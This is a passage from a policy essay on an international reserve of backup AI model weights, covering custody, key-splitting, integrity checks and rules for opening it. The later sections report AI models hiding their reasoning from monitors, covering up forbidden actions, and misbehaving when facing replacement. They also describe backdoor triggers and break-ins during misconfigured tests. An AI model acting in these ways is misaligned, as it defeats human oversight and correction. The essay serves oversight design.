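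Companies have some ways to resist. According to RUSI, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. But Microsoft would probably have to sue in the courts of the country that gave the order, and it would have to obey in the meantime unless a judge intervened. RUSI also notes that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US Defense Department over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that Washington had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A company that depends on its government for contracts and permissions has little bargaining power against it.

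A company could still do what the Ulba plant does for the fuel bank. It would run the building and maintain the machines under contract, while an international body owned the machines and decided who could use them. That body would have the help of the company's engineers without relying on the company to stand up to pressure. It would also need a way to replace the contractor quickly. In Kazakhstan, the state must make sure the work continues if the plant's operator closes down or cannot do it.

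### Comparing the candidates

Nobody has measured any of these qualities, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases above.

| Custodian | Acceptable to both rivals | Free of any stake | Skill | Able to refuse a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-type agency | Probably | Fairly | Low at first | Low, unless each rival protects it from the other |
| One neutral state | Possibly | Depends on its trade and alliances | Varies | Low |
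| Group of middle powers | If each rival helps to choose the members | Less so, since members may want advanced AI themselves | Good if they pool staff | Moderate |
| Company | Unlikely | No | Highest | Very low against its own government |
| Several custodians at once | Probably | Their interests may partly offset each other | Depends on who joins | Highest, since a rival must press several of them |

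A UN-type agency is the easiest to accept because both rivals would be members and neither would control it. Harvey notes that when the IAEA was setting up the fuel bank, 14 of the 35 governments on its Board belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, and most decisions needed only a simple majority. An AI agency would lack the IAEA's decades of technical experience, and many of the people it would want to hire work for American or Chinese companies. The fuel bank took nine years to fill, which suggests that an AI agency would also be slow to set up.

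A single neutral state could act sooner, but one might not volunteer. *Kazakhstan's Nuclear Legacy Offers Lessons in Age of AI and Geopolitical Rivalry* (Kemelova, 2026) reports a discussion of why Kazakhstan gave up the world's fourth-largest nuclear arsenal. Laura Holgate, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, said Kazakhstan's leaders saw the weapons as a "risk of insecurity rather than a source of security", because they could have drawn the new country into confrontations with larger powers. A government offered the only spare copies of the world's strongest AI models might reason the same way. Kazakhstan was happy to host the fuel bank, which brought prestige and little danger, but an AI reserve would bring much more prestige and much more danger.

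Middle powers acting together would be harder to bully and could share the cost, but much depends on who controls the group. Russia's international enrichment centre at Angarsk, which is separate from the fuel reserve there, is formally a joint company. When Harvey wrote, Russia's Rosatom held 80 per cent of it, Kazakh and Ukrainian companies held 10 per cent each, and Russia was always to keep a majority. Shareholders got preference when the centre sold its services. Few people would consider it neutral, and Russia and Ukraine have since gone to war. A group holding an AI reserve would need to limit each member's share and have rules for continuing if two members became enemies.

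The method for choosing arbitrators in Kazakhstan's agreement could also work for choosing members. The United States would name some countries, China would name the same number, and those countries would together choose one more to hold the casting vote. Each rival would then have sympathetic members, but neither would have a majority. The drawback is that the two groups might vote as blocs, leaving every difficult decision to the country under the most pressure from both sides.

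The middle powers would also have a stake, since some would like to build advanced AI themselves, as Abecassis and colleagues urge. If a group of them held the reserve and also built models, its members might prefer the shared successor to fail, because customers would then have to turn to them. The rivals could reasonably insist that any country holding part of the reserve not compete to build advanced AI, though this would exclude some of the most capable candidates.

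### Would the custodian become a great power?

Suppose the rivals choose a custodian they both trust, delete their own models, and discover ten years later that the shared successor is misaligned. They shut it down, which leaves the custodian with the only working advanced AI. With 85,000 H100-equivalents, it could run about 680 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model, which is a lot of expertise for an organisation that may have a few hundred staff. It could ask for money or favours before helping a government, or help its friends first. The objection is that the rivals would have avoided domination by each other only by letting the custodian dominate them both. The nuclear fuel bank does not raise this worry because it is too small.

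Even a custodian with a sincere director might decide that two governments which had just come close to disaster should not have powerful AI back yet. That decision could be right, but nobody would have given the custodian authority to make it, and governments that could foresee such a refusal would keep secret backups.

The objection is serious, though it somewhat overstates how free the custodian would be. The two rivals would still have their armies, and far more chips than the custodian once they recovered them from the successor. The custodian would depend on its host for electricity and protection. Its advantage would also shrink as soon as it released the weights or the rivals trained a new model. But training could take months, and having the world's only advanced AI for even that long might be enough to gain a lasting advantage, particularly if the models were good at finding weaknesses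 in others' computer networks.

One reply is to store only a modest model, so that the reserve is too weak for anyone to dominate others with it. That would work well against an ambitious custodian, but it would make the reserve less useful against a hostile successor. Dividing custody is more promising. One body could hold the weights in one country, another could run the chips somewhere else, and a third could decide when to open the reserve, so that none of them could use it alone.

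Some illustrative numbers show what division gains and loses. Let p be the chance that any one custodian misbehaves or gives way to pressure over the life of the agreement, and n the number of custodians. If they fail independently of one another:

chance that all of them fail = pⁿ

chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three custodians each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, all three will fail only once in 8,000 times, but at least one will fail about once in seven times. If all three must agree to open the reserve, misuse is very unlikely, but there is about a one in seven chance that somebody blocks a legitimate opening. If each custodian instead has a complete copy and can act alone, the reserve will almost certainly be available, but there is about a one in seven chance that somebody misuses it. Splitting a key so that, for example, any three of five holders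 can open the reserve is a compromise.

The calculation depends heavily on the custodians being independent of one another. Three custodians that all rely on American cloud companies, or all export mainly to China, might all give in to pressure from the same government. The designer should therefore choose hosts with different trading partners and different suppliers, even if some of them are less efficient. The chance that a custodian fails is also a guess, and pressure would be greatest in a crisis, when the reserve is most needed.

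Separating the weights from the chips restrains the custodian much more than it restrains the rivals. The rivals have plenty of their own chips, so the body holding the weights would still have to guard them as carefully as if it held the whole reserve.

Keeping the weights and the chips apart also protects less once the reserve is open, because they have to be combined to be used. The people running the chips would then control the only advanced AI in service. Observers from both rivals could watch them work, and a second site could stand ready to take over if the operators refused to stop. The deciding body could also open only part of the reserve at first, enough to keep hospitals running but too little to threaten a government.

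## Locking the reserve and checking that it is intact

Dividing custody among several holders helps only if no holder can open the reserve alone. Cryptography can enforce this for the weights. The custodian encrypts the model and splits the key so that a set number of holders must act together to use it, an arrangement called a *threshold scheme*. A thief who takes only the encrypted file cannot run the model, so the custodian could keep copies in a dozen countries, including the two rivals, and losing one site to a fire or a missile would do little harm.

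### How to split a key

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a puzzle about 11 scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

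f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again. Each holder gets the height of the line at one point:

f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11, f(3) = 14

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 calculate the slope as 11 − 8 = 3, then go back one step from 8 to get 8 − 3 = 5. Holders 1 and 3 calculate the slope as (14 − 8) ÷ 2 = 3 and also get 5. Holders 2 and 3 calculate the slope as 14 − 11 = 3, then go back two steps from 11 to get 11 − (2 × 3) = 5.

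Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that the line has height 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves 8 after subtracting 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share.

Real keys are much longer numbers. A scheme that needs six holders uses a curve determined by six points instead of a line, but the reasoning is the same.

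The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret, by adding a random line through zero. Adding 6x to the line above gives new shares of 14, 6 and 15 but leaves the secret at 5. A spy who stole the old 8 from holder 1 and later the new 6 from holder 2 would wrongly calculate 10. If the holders change their shares regularly, a spy has to steal enough of them between one change and the next. The holders must destroy their old shares, though, because two old shares still reveal the secret.

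Shamir's guarantee holds however much computing power the thief has. The encryption of the weights has no such guarantee, which matters if the failed successor is better at breaking codes than the people who chose the cipher. A cautious custodian could skip encryption and split the weights themselves. Each piece would be the same size as the original, so nine pieces of a 10-terabyte model would fill 90 terabytes, which is still cheap to store. But nobody could then leave copies in the open, and every holder would have to guard a large file instead of a short key.

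If the holders combine their shares on one machine to rebuild the key, whoever controls that machine can keep the key. *Threshold encryption* avoids this. As *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes it, anyone can encrypt a file with a single public key, and each holder then uses their share to produce a partial decryption that reveals nothing on its own. The holders combine only these partial decryptions, so nobody ever has the master key. They could therefore open the weaker backup and leave the national models sealed.

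One dishonest holder could still ruin the result by sending a false partial decryption. *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG* (2022) notes that some schemes prevent this by letting everyone check each contribution, and a reserve would need such a scheme.

### A lock with nine holders

William MacAskill proposes a lock of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), part of the series on a US-led project modelled on Intelsat. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the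 founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

Both measures guard against the United States taking full control once the project has built AGI. The design is for a working AI project, not a backup, but the same lock would suit a reserve.

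Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six founders can open the lock. Any four can keep it shut, because they leave only five. To see how well this works, suppose that each founder has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured, meaning that someone bribes, hacks or coerces it into misusing its share. (The figure is illustrative.) There are 84 ways to choose six founders from nine, so

chance that exactly six are captured = 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.000061

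chance that seven or more are captured ≈ 0.000003

The total is about 0.006 per cent, or one in 16,000. Now suppose instead that each founder has a 10 per cent chance of being absent when the reserve should open, perhaps because it has lost its share. The lock still opens if no more than three are absent:

chance that 0, 1, 2 or 3 are absent ≈ 0.387 + 0.387 + 0.172 + 0.045 ≈ 0.992

That leaves about a 0.8 per cent chance, or one in 120, that the holders cannot open it.

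These are good odds, but they assume that the founders fail independently, and all nine are American allies. Even a 2 per cent chance of the United States persuading enough of them at once would raise the chance of a wrongful opening to at least 2 per cent, about 300 times the figure above. They might also all refuse together to open the reserve. The lock would stop the United States from acting alone, as MacAskill intends, but it would do little to reassure China, which is not a founder and would hold no part of the key.

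The treaty's rule for releasing the weights also differs from the rule for decrypting them. Release would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52 per cent, so it would have a veto under the treaty. But six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States. A reserve should avoid this mismatch, because in a crisis the holders would be arguing over whether to obey the treaty or use their keys.

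Kill switches raise the opposite problem if any one leader can use them alone. If each founder again has a 10 per cent chance of misusing a switch, the chance that at least one of the nine does so is 61 per cent. A research project could tolerate that risk because it can restart its computers, but a reserve that was keeping hospitals running could not. Requiring three leaders to agree would cut the chance to about 5 per cent.

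### Should each rival have a veto?

Requiring every holder's agreement is the simplest way to reassure everyone, but it gives each holder a veto, which Shamir warned "can paralyze the activities of the group". This happened in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of academic cryptographers. IACR had split the key to the results among three trustees and required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost their part, and nobody could decrypt the result. IACR cancelled the election, started a new one and changed the rule to require any two of the three parts (IACR, 2025).

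Readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), objected that two trustees could now collude. One suggested requiring three of five shares, which would still work if any two were lost and would prevent any two dishonest trustees from decrypting the votes by themselves. The cryptographers could hold their election again, but two rivals that had deleted their own models would have no such fallback if they lost the key to the reserve.

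Requiring everyone's agreement also gives an attacker more targets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study of how states could check compliance with AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider splitting the power to license AI chips among several sites. If five sites each hold a necessary key, destroying any one of them stops all future licences.

The United States and China would probably still want vetoes, since each would fear the other holders releasing powerful models against its wishes. Shamir points out that some holders can have more shares than others, which makes a compromise possible. Suppose that, of the nine holders, the United States and China get two shares each and the seven other countries get one each, and that opening the reserve takes eight of the 11 shares. The seven countries have only seven shares, so they need the United States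 or China to join them. If one of those two refuses, the other can still open the reserve with six of the seven.

The table compares this with a full veto and with MacAskill's threshold, using the same illustrative 10 per cent chances. In the last column, one rival is certain to refuse, and each of the other holders has a 10 per cent chance of being absent.

| Rule | Opens wrongly | Fails to open | Fails to open if one rival refuses |
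|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivals and any four of the other seven | 0.003% | 19% | 100% |
| Eight of 11 shares, with two for each rival | 0.003% | 4% | 23% |
| Any six of the nine holders | 0.006% | 0.8% | 4% |

The last column matters most, because a rival that was benefiting from the failed successor would have a strong reason to refuse to open the reserve. On these numbers, a full veto hardly reduces wrongful openings, and it lets the least neutral holders keep the reserve shut. The rule of any six is the most dependable in an emergency, but it lets six of the smaller countries open the reserve over both rivals' objections, which neither rival is likely to accept. The weighted rule seems the best of the three, although a 23 per cent chance of failure is uncomfortably high for a last resort.

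### What locked hardware can add

A split key protects the weights only until the holders use it. The weights then have to go into a machine's memory, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy them. The key also does not protect the chips, which a thief could use to run any other model.

*Confidential computing* helps prevent the weights from being copied. A chip with this feature keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, and it can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. Some leading AI chips already have this feature, according to Harack and colleagues. The holders could set the weights to decrypt only on chips that prove they are running the approved program. Operators could then query the model without being able to read its weights.

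Someone with physical access to the hardware might still extract the data or change the program, so Harack and colleagues want both sides to inspect the machines and then monitor them continuously. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, because nobody can prevent it entirely. That standard is reasonable for chips, because the custodian can respond after discovering interference, but poor for weights, because a copy may be in another country by the time the custodian sees a broken seal.

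A slow network connection is a cruder way to protect a model. At one megabyte a second, a 10-terabyte model would take 116 days to send out, but the same line could carry well over 100,000 words of answers every second. A reserve that served whole countries would need faster lines, which would weaken this protection.

Locks inside the chips would make the hardware less useful to a thief. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each of which blocks essential functions unless it receives a valid licence. Together the circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. A licence could cover a fixed amount of computation, so the holders could close the reserve again by declining to issue another. But Ansari finds no working prototype of on-chip metering, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that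 it would be another four years before enough chips had it. A reserve could avoid most of those last four years because it needs the locks only on its own chips, though a manufacturer would have to make those chips specially.

Each rival would also have to trust whoever made the locks. Harack and colleagues write that Pakistan's government worried that American technology for securing its nuclear weapons might let the United States stop Pakistan from using them. Nobody found a way to settle that doubt. China could have the same worry about American chips, since no one can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

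Simpler devices outside the chip, such as equipment that records network traffic, avoid much of this difficulty. The two rivals could make them together in older factories, and Harack and colleagues think they might take as little as several months to design and install. For now, a reserve would have to rely on these devices, on confidential computing and on guards whom both rivals can watch.

### Proving that the files are still there

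Anthropic has already made the kind of promise a custodian would make. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on old models and the finding that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The promise is easy to keep, so there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the announcement gives outsiders no way to check, and the promise lapses if the company closes, so it would not be enough for two rivals that relied on a reserve for their security.

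When a model arrives, the custodian could begin by running the encrypted file through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string, called its fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would list each model's fingerprint, its maker, the computing power used to build it and its test results.

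The fingerprint will reveal a swapped file when the holders open the reserve, but that is too late to find another model. A custodian can prove that it still has the file only by answering a new question whose answer requires the file, because it could repeat the fingerprint after deleting everything else.

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2013) describes a simple way to check that a custodian still holds an intact file. Before the deposit, a rival combines the file with a secret random number, calculates the hash and keeps the result. Later it reveals the number, asks the custodian to do the same calculation and compares the results. Each number works only once, and the custodian has to read the whole file each time. Juels and Kaliski reject this method as too resource-intensive for large archives, but it could be practical for a reserve with a few models. Monthly checks for ten years would need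 120 stored results per model, and each reading of the file would take minutes.

Their own method, a *proof of retrievability*, takes less computation and allows more frequent checks. The depositor encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it that look like all the others. The rival asks for the blocks at some of the check positions and compares them with the values it expects. The custodian cannot tell which blocks are checks, so if it has lost a large part of the file, it will have lost some of them too.

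The number of checks needed is surprisingly small. If 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing the gap, so

chance that n checks find it = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 99 per cent at n = 459. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give the figure as 460 for a file of 10,000 blocks, and the number stays about the same for much larger files. A 10-terabyte model cut into one-megabyte blocks has ten million blocks, but the custodian would have to read less than half a gigabyte for 459 checks. One version of their scheme lets anyone run the checks, so both rivals could do so without seeing the weights.

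Random checks are bad at finding small losses. If one of those ten million blocks were missing, 459 checks would have about a 0.005 per cent chance of finding it, and one corrupted block might spoil an encrypted file. Both papers solve this with *error-correcting codes*, extra data from which a computer can rebuild damaged parts. The custodian can then repair small losses, and any loss too big to repair is big enough for the checks to find. Juels and Kaliski put the extra storage at about 15 per cent, or 1.5 terabytes here.

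The key needs checking as well, because an intact file is useless if too many holders have lost their shares of the key. With threshold encryption, the holders could test their shares every month by decrypting a harmless message encrypted under the same public key. The test would reveal a missing share while enough others remained to replace it. This would work only if decryption did not require every share, as it did under the cryptographers' rule. The holders would also have to make sure that the test message was not really the key to one of the models.

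Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that a custodian can pass every test and still refuse to hand over the file. The proofs also do not prevent a loss; they only detect it, so the custodian needs copies at several sites.

### Checking that the file is the right model

A depositor could hand over 10 terabytes of random noise, or an old model under a new name. The custodian would store it intact and pass every retention check for decades. Encryption makes this deception easier because nobody can look inside. Someone therefore has to certify the model before it is locked away.

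The rivals will want to keep their best models secret from each other, and also their tests, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which both sides would build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a country close to neither. Nothing would normally go in or out unless both agreed. One side would bring its model and the other its tests, the computers would run the tests, and only the results would leave. The centre would then delete the data.

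A deposit could work in much the same way. Before the model left the building, staff from both sides would also encrypt the copy they had just tested and register its fingerprint, so the depositor would have no chance to swap it.

The testers would also need to know that the depositor had been using this model. They could give it the same questions as the public version and compare the answers. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter check, in which the depositor's working chips receive a surprise problem. The chips can solve it in about 50 milliseconds only if the registered model is already in their memory, because loading it from elsewhere would take seconds. No one has yet designed a suitable problem.

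If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, human examiners could look at parts of the model and report a simple yes or no. Unlike a computer's memory, an examiner's cannot be erased, so examiners might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years. Harack and colleagues also consider making them live in isolation, but doubt this would be workable in most cases.

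Each side in the data centre might keep the right to erase everything in the building at once if there is an attack. This does no lasting harm when the owner of a model has another copy at home. The same right would be dangerous in a reserve, which might hold the only copy, because using it would amount to a veto that nobody could reverse. Storing encrypted copies at other sites would remove this danger and still let each side shut down the building.

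Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but warn that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They think checking AI agreements in general depends on whether such a centre can work, and a reserve would depend on that too.

Tests can show what a model is able to do, but even a perfect test centre could not rule out planted faults. A depositor might train its model to behave well until it receives a secret phrase, and then to sabotage its work or reveal abilities it had hidden. If the phrase were ten words picked at random from a list of 50,000, there would be about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, far too many to try. This is another reason to keep a weaker model that neither rival built alone and use it to monitor the others when they run.

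The custodian also has to know that a stored model will still start, because a sealed model has no customers to notice if it stops working. In the forum discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggests restarting old models from time to time. Running one once a month would take very little computing power, but the costs would rise if the software it depends on proved difficult to reinstall. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying customers can still use that model, which the company retired in January 2026, so any fault in the software should soon come to light. Anthropic has not promised this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it keeps running.

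Each test run requires decrypting the weights, which risks a leak. If that risk were 0.5 per cent per run, an illustrative figure, testing every three months for ten years would carry about an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak, compared with about 5 per cent for yearly tests. The custodian could reduce the risk further by using the weaker model for routine drills and running the national models only when they arrive and when the chips are replaced. Staff would compare the answers from each run with those they recorded at certification.

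## Writing the rules for opening it

A sealed reserve is useless in an emergency if its holders cannot agree that the emergency has begun. Most of the fuel bank's conditions for a sale need new wording for AI, and a few have no AI equivalent.

### Adapting the fuel bank's conditions

The table sets the terms on which the IAEA sells uranium beside one possible version for an AI reserve.

| Fuel bank | AI reserve |
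|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted a power plant's supply | The successor has stopped working, has disobeyed an order to stop, or probably has aims its builders did not intend |
| The country cannot get uranium any other way | Operators have tried a restart, an older version and a partial shutdown, or had no time to |
| The country has a clean safeguards record | No counterpart, because both rivals must get access or neither |
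| The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement | Inspectors from both sides can enter every site that uses the reserve |
| The uranium may only become fuel for a power reactor | The models may only examine the successor, defend networks and run listed services |
| The buyer pays to restock the bank | Users pay for electricity and worn-out chips, since the weights need no restocking |
| No counterpart, because the reactor uses up the fuel | Permission ends on a set date, and inspectors certify that the models are off every machine |

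**What counts as failure.** If hospitals in several countries lose the successor for six hours, nobody will dispute that it has failed. Disobedience is nearly as clear, provided the rivals have already agreed whose orders it must follow. Failure is hardest to establish when the successor has hidden aims.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), faces a similar difficulty. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. Its researchers would have preferred to limit what new models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. The draft instead limits the arithmetic used in training to 10²⁴ operations, because a number leaves less room for dispute than a description.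 A reserve's rules could similarly define a stoppage in hours and disobedience in minutes. No such measure exists for hidden aims, so somebody has to judge how likely they are.

**Lesser remedies.** Asking operators to try a restart first is sensible, but a government that wanted to keep the successor could keep delaying by suggesting another remedy. The rules should set one time limit for all such remedies, perhaps 48 hours. Some remedies would also warn a hostile successor that people suspected it. The deciders need the power to skip those, and a way to confer without using any system the successor runs.

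**Who may apply.** A country asks the fuel bank for uranium for its own use, but anyone applying to an AI reserve would be asking on behalf of everybody. Applications should be open to either rival, the head of the inspection body, and perhaps any five other countries that depend on the successor. Engineers who work with the successor every day may notice a problem first, and they could take their evidence to the inspectors through protected channels like those in MIRI's draft.

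**Permitted uses.** A rule equivalent to the fuel bank's ban on further enrichment would forbid retraining the models, training other models on their answers, and using them for weapons work. The custodian could enforce much of this by running the models on its own chips and giving each rival an equal share of their time. Network defence is harder to police because the same ability to find weaknesses can be used to repair or exploit them.

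**Closing the reserve again.** Under MIRI's draft, broken or surplus chips still count as working until officials certify their destruction. A custodian could likewise assume that any machine that has run a sealed model still holds a copy until inspectors from both sides certify that it is clean. This works after a false alarm. After a real failure, the rivals have no older arrangement to go back to, so the reserve has to stay open until they have a replacement. Meanwhile, both depend on the backup AI, so the custodian should keep at least one model sealed throughout in case that AI fails too.

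### How sure should the deciders be?

Suppose the deciders think there is a chance *p* that the successor has failed. If they open the reserve and the successor was sound, they pay a cost F, because services have switched over for nothing and powerful models have run unnecessarily. If they leave the reserve shut and the successor has failed, the cost is M. On average,

cost of opening = (1 − p) × F

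cost of waiting = p × M

Opening is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If F is 10 and M is 90, the deciders should open the reserve whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10 per cent. (All figures in this and later calculations are illustrative.) At exactly 10 per cent, nine openings in ten would be needless. Governments would have to accept that in advance, or the first false alarm might make them too cautious to act on the next warning.

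This assumes that the reserve prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction *r* of it, the rule becomes

p > F ÷ (F + r × M)

A reserve that averts a fifth of the loss should stay shut until the chance reaches 10 ÷ (10 + 18), or about 36 per cent. So opening a weak backup, or one that may share the successor's flaw, requires much stronger evidence.

The formulas also include F only when the successor was sound, although some of the harm, such as a leak of the weights, would happen either way. If every opening causes the full harm F, the threshold becomes F ÷ (r × M), which is 11 per cent for a perfect reserve and 56 per cent for one that averts a fifth of the loss.

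Nobody can measure F or M, but the rivals can argue about them while neither knows which side a failure would favour, and write the resulting percentage into the agreement.

### Opening in stages

The deciders can lower F by opening the reserve in three stages. In the first, *diagnosis*, the custodian runs the independent model and the evaluation tools on isolated chips to study the successor's records. In the second, *defence*, the reserve's models protect computer networks and power grids while the successor stays in service. In the third, *full use*, the reserve's models replace the successor.

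A needless diagnosis does very little harm, because it transfers no service and leaves the national models sealed. The table divides the same F of 10 among the stages and applies the formula to each.

| Stage | Extra cost if the successor is sound | Extra loss averted if it has failed | Go ahead above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.1 | 9 | 1% |
| Defence | 1.9 | 27 | 7% |
| Full use | 8 | 36 | 18% |

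Opening everything at once would avert the same 72 but would make sense only above 12 per cent. Opening in stages lets the deciders start investigating at 1 per cent and wait for better evidence before taking the expensive step.

Here is how that might go. Suppose the successor has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and an alarm goes off in 90 per cent of the years when it fails and 5 per cent of the years when it does not. After an alarm,

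chance of a real failure = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15 per cent

This is enough for diagnosis and defence but not for full use. Suppose diagnosis finds a fault in 70 per cent of failed systems and wrongly reports one in 2 per cent of sound systems. If it finds a fault, the chance that the system has failed rises to 86 per cent, and full use can begin. If it finds none, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and the custodian can end the defence stage.

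The sums assume that the alarm and the diagnosis are independent. A successor that can deceive one might well deceive the other, so a clean result should reassure the deciders less than the sums imply. Stages also take time, so the deciders should be able to skip straight to full use if the successor is openly attacking power grids.

### Rivals who want the wrong answer

The two rivals will not share these costs equally. Suppose that one of them, A, does particularly well out of the successor, perhaps because a fault has tilted its advice towards A's companies. A would lose a further 30 as soon as full use began, whether or not the successor had failed. A's own threshold for opening everything at once is then

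(10 + 30) ÷ (10 + 90) = 40 per cent

For the last of the three stages, A's threshold is (8 + 30) ÷ (8 + 36), or 86 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for everyone else. Between those two figures, A has a reason to block an opening that the others should want. A's officials could do so without lying, because evidence about hidden aims nearly always has an innocent reading, which they could sincerely prefer.

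The other rival, B, may have the opposite incentive. When B was weak, it might have accepted a small weight in the successor's goals, and it might now expect to do better with the old models back in service. If opening the reserve is worth more than 10 to B, that outweighs F, and B would gain by alleging a failure it knew had not happened.

It would be better to make false allegations unrewarding than to punish applicants who turn out to be wrong. With a threshold of 10 per cent, honest applicants will often be wrong, and punishment would teach them to keep quiet. An application could start only the diagnosis, give the accuser no access to the models, and bring inspectors into the accuser's data centres as well as its rival's. A government that planned to use the alarm as cover for restarting a secret backup would then risk inspectors finding it.

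### What the deciders would know

The easiest evidence to gather is what the successor writes. Developers commonly have one AI read another's actions and the text in which it plans them. This method is getting weaker, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. One reason, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

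Investigators can look inside the model instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI to describe in words the numbers that pass through a model as it works, and a second to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which an inspector would also want to know about the successor.

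Even so, Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic works on these tools, does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The training rewards descriptions that let the second AI rebuild the numbers, whether or not they are true. Both translating AIs also begin as copies of the model under study, so a reserve's inspectors would be relying on retrained copies of a suspect model to report that model's thinking.

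Searching the successor's records would produce an enormous number of false leads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 session records. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

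That is reassuring about the final search, but it is worrying that Anthropic first missed a case for months. It was searching its own records for something fairly concrete, contact with the open internet, and had every reason to find it. Hidden aims leave a much less obvious trace. The reviewer was also a Claude model examining the conduct of other Claude models, and a reserve should give that job to its independent model.

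**Access for outsiders.** The inspectors would need to see far more than the successor's public behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident, see complete records and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is too slow for the defence stage. A narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, but the defence stage will still have to rely on partial findings.

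Two companies have begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has employee-like access and states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

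METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but problems remained. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Reserve inspectors should have at least that right, because the smaller countries voting on an opening may see only a summary.

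OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Four outside groups will each work within an agreed scope, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on themselves or on later models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. Lawyers and security officials could narrow a promise of full access to the successor in the same way when they write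 the details, so the rivals should agree the details before they retire their old systems.

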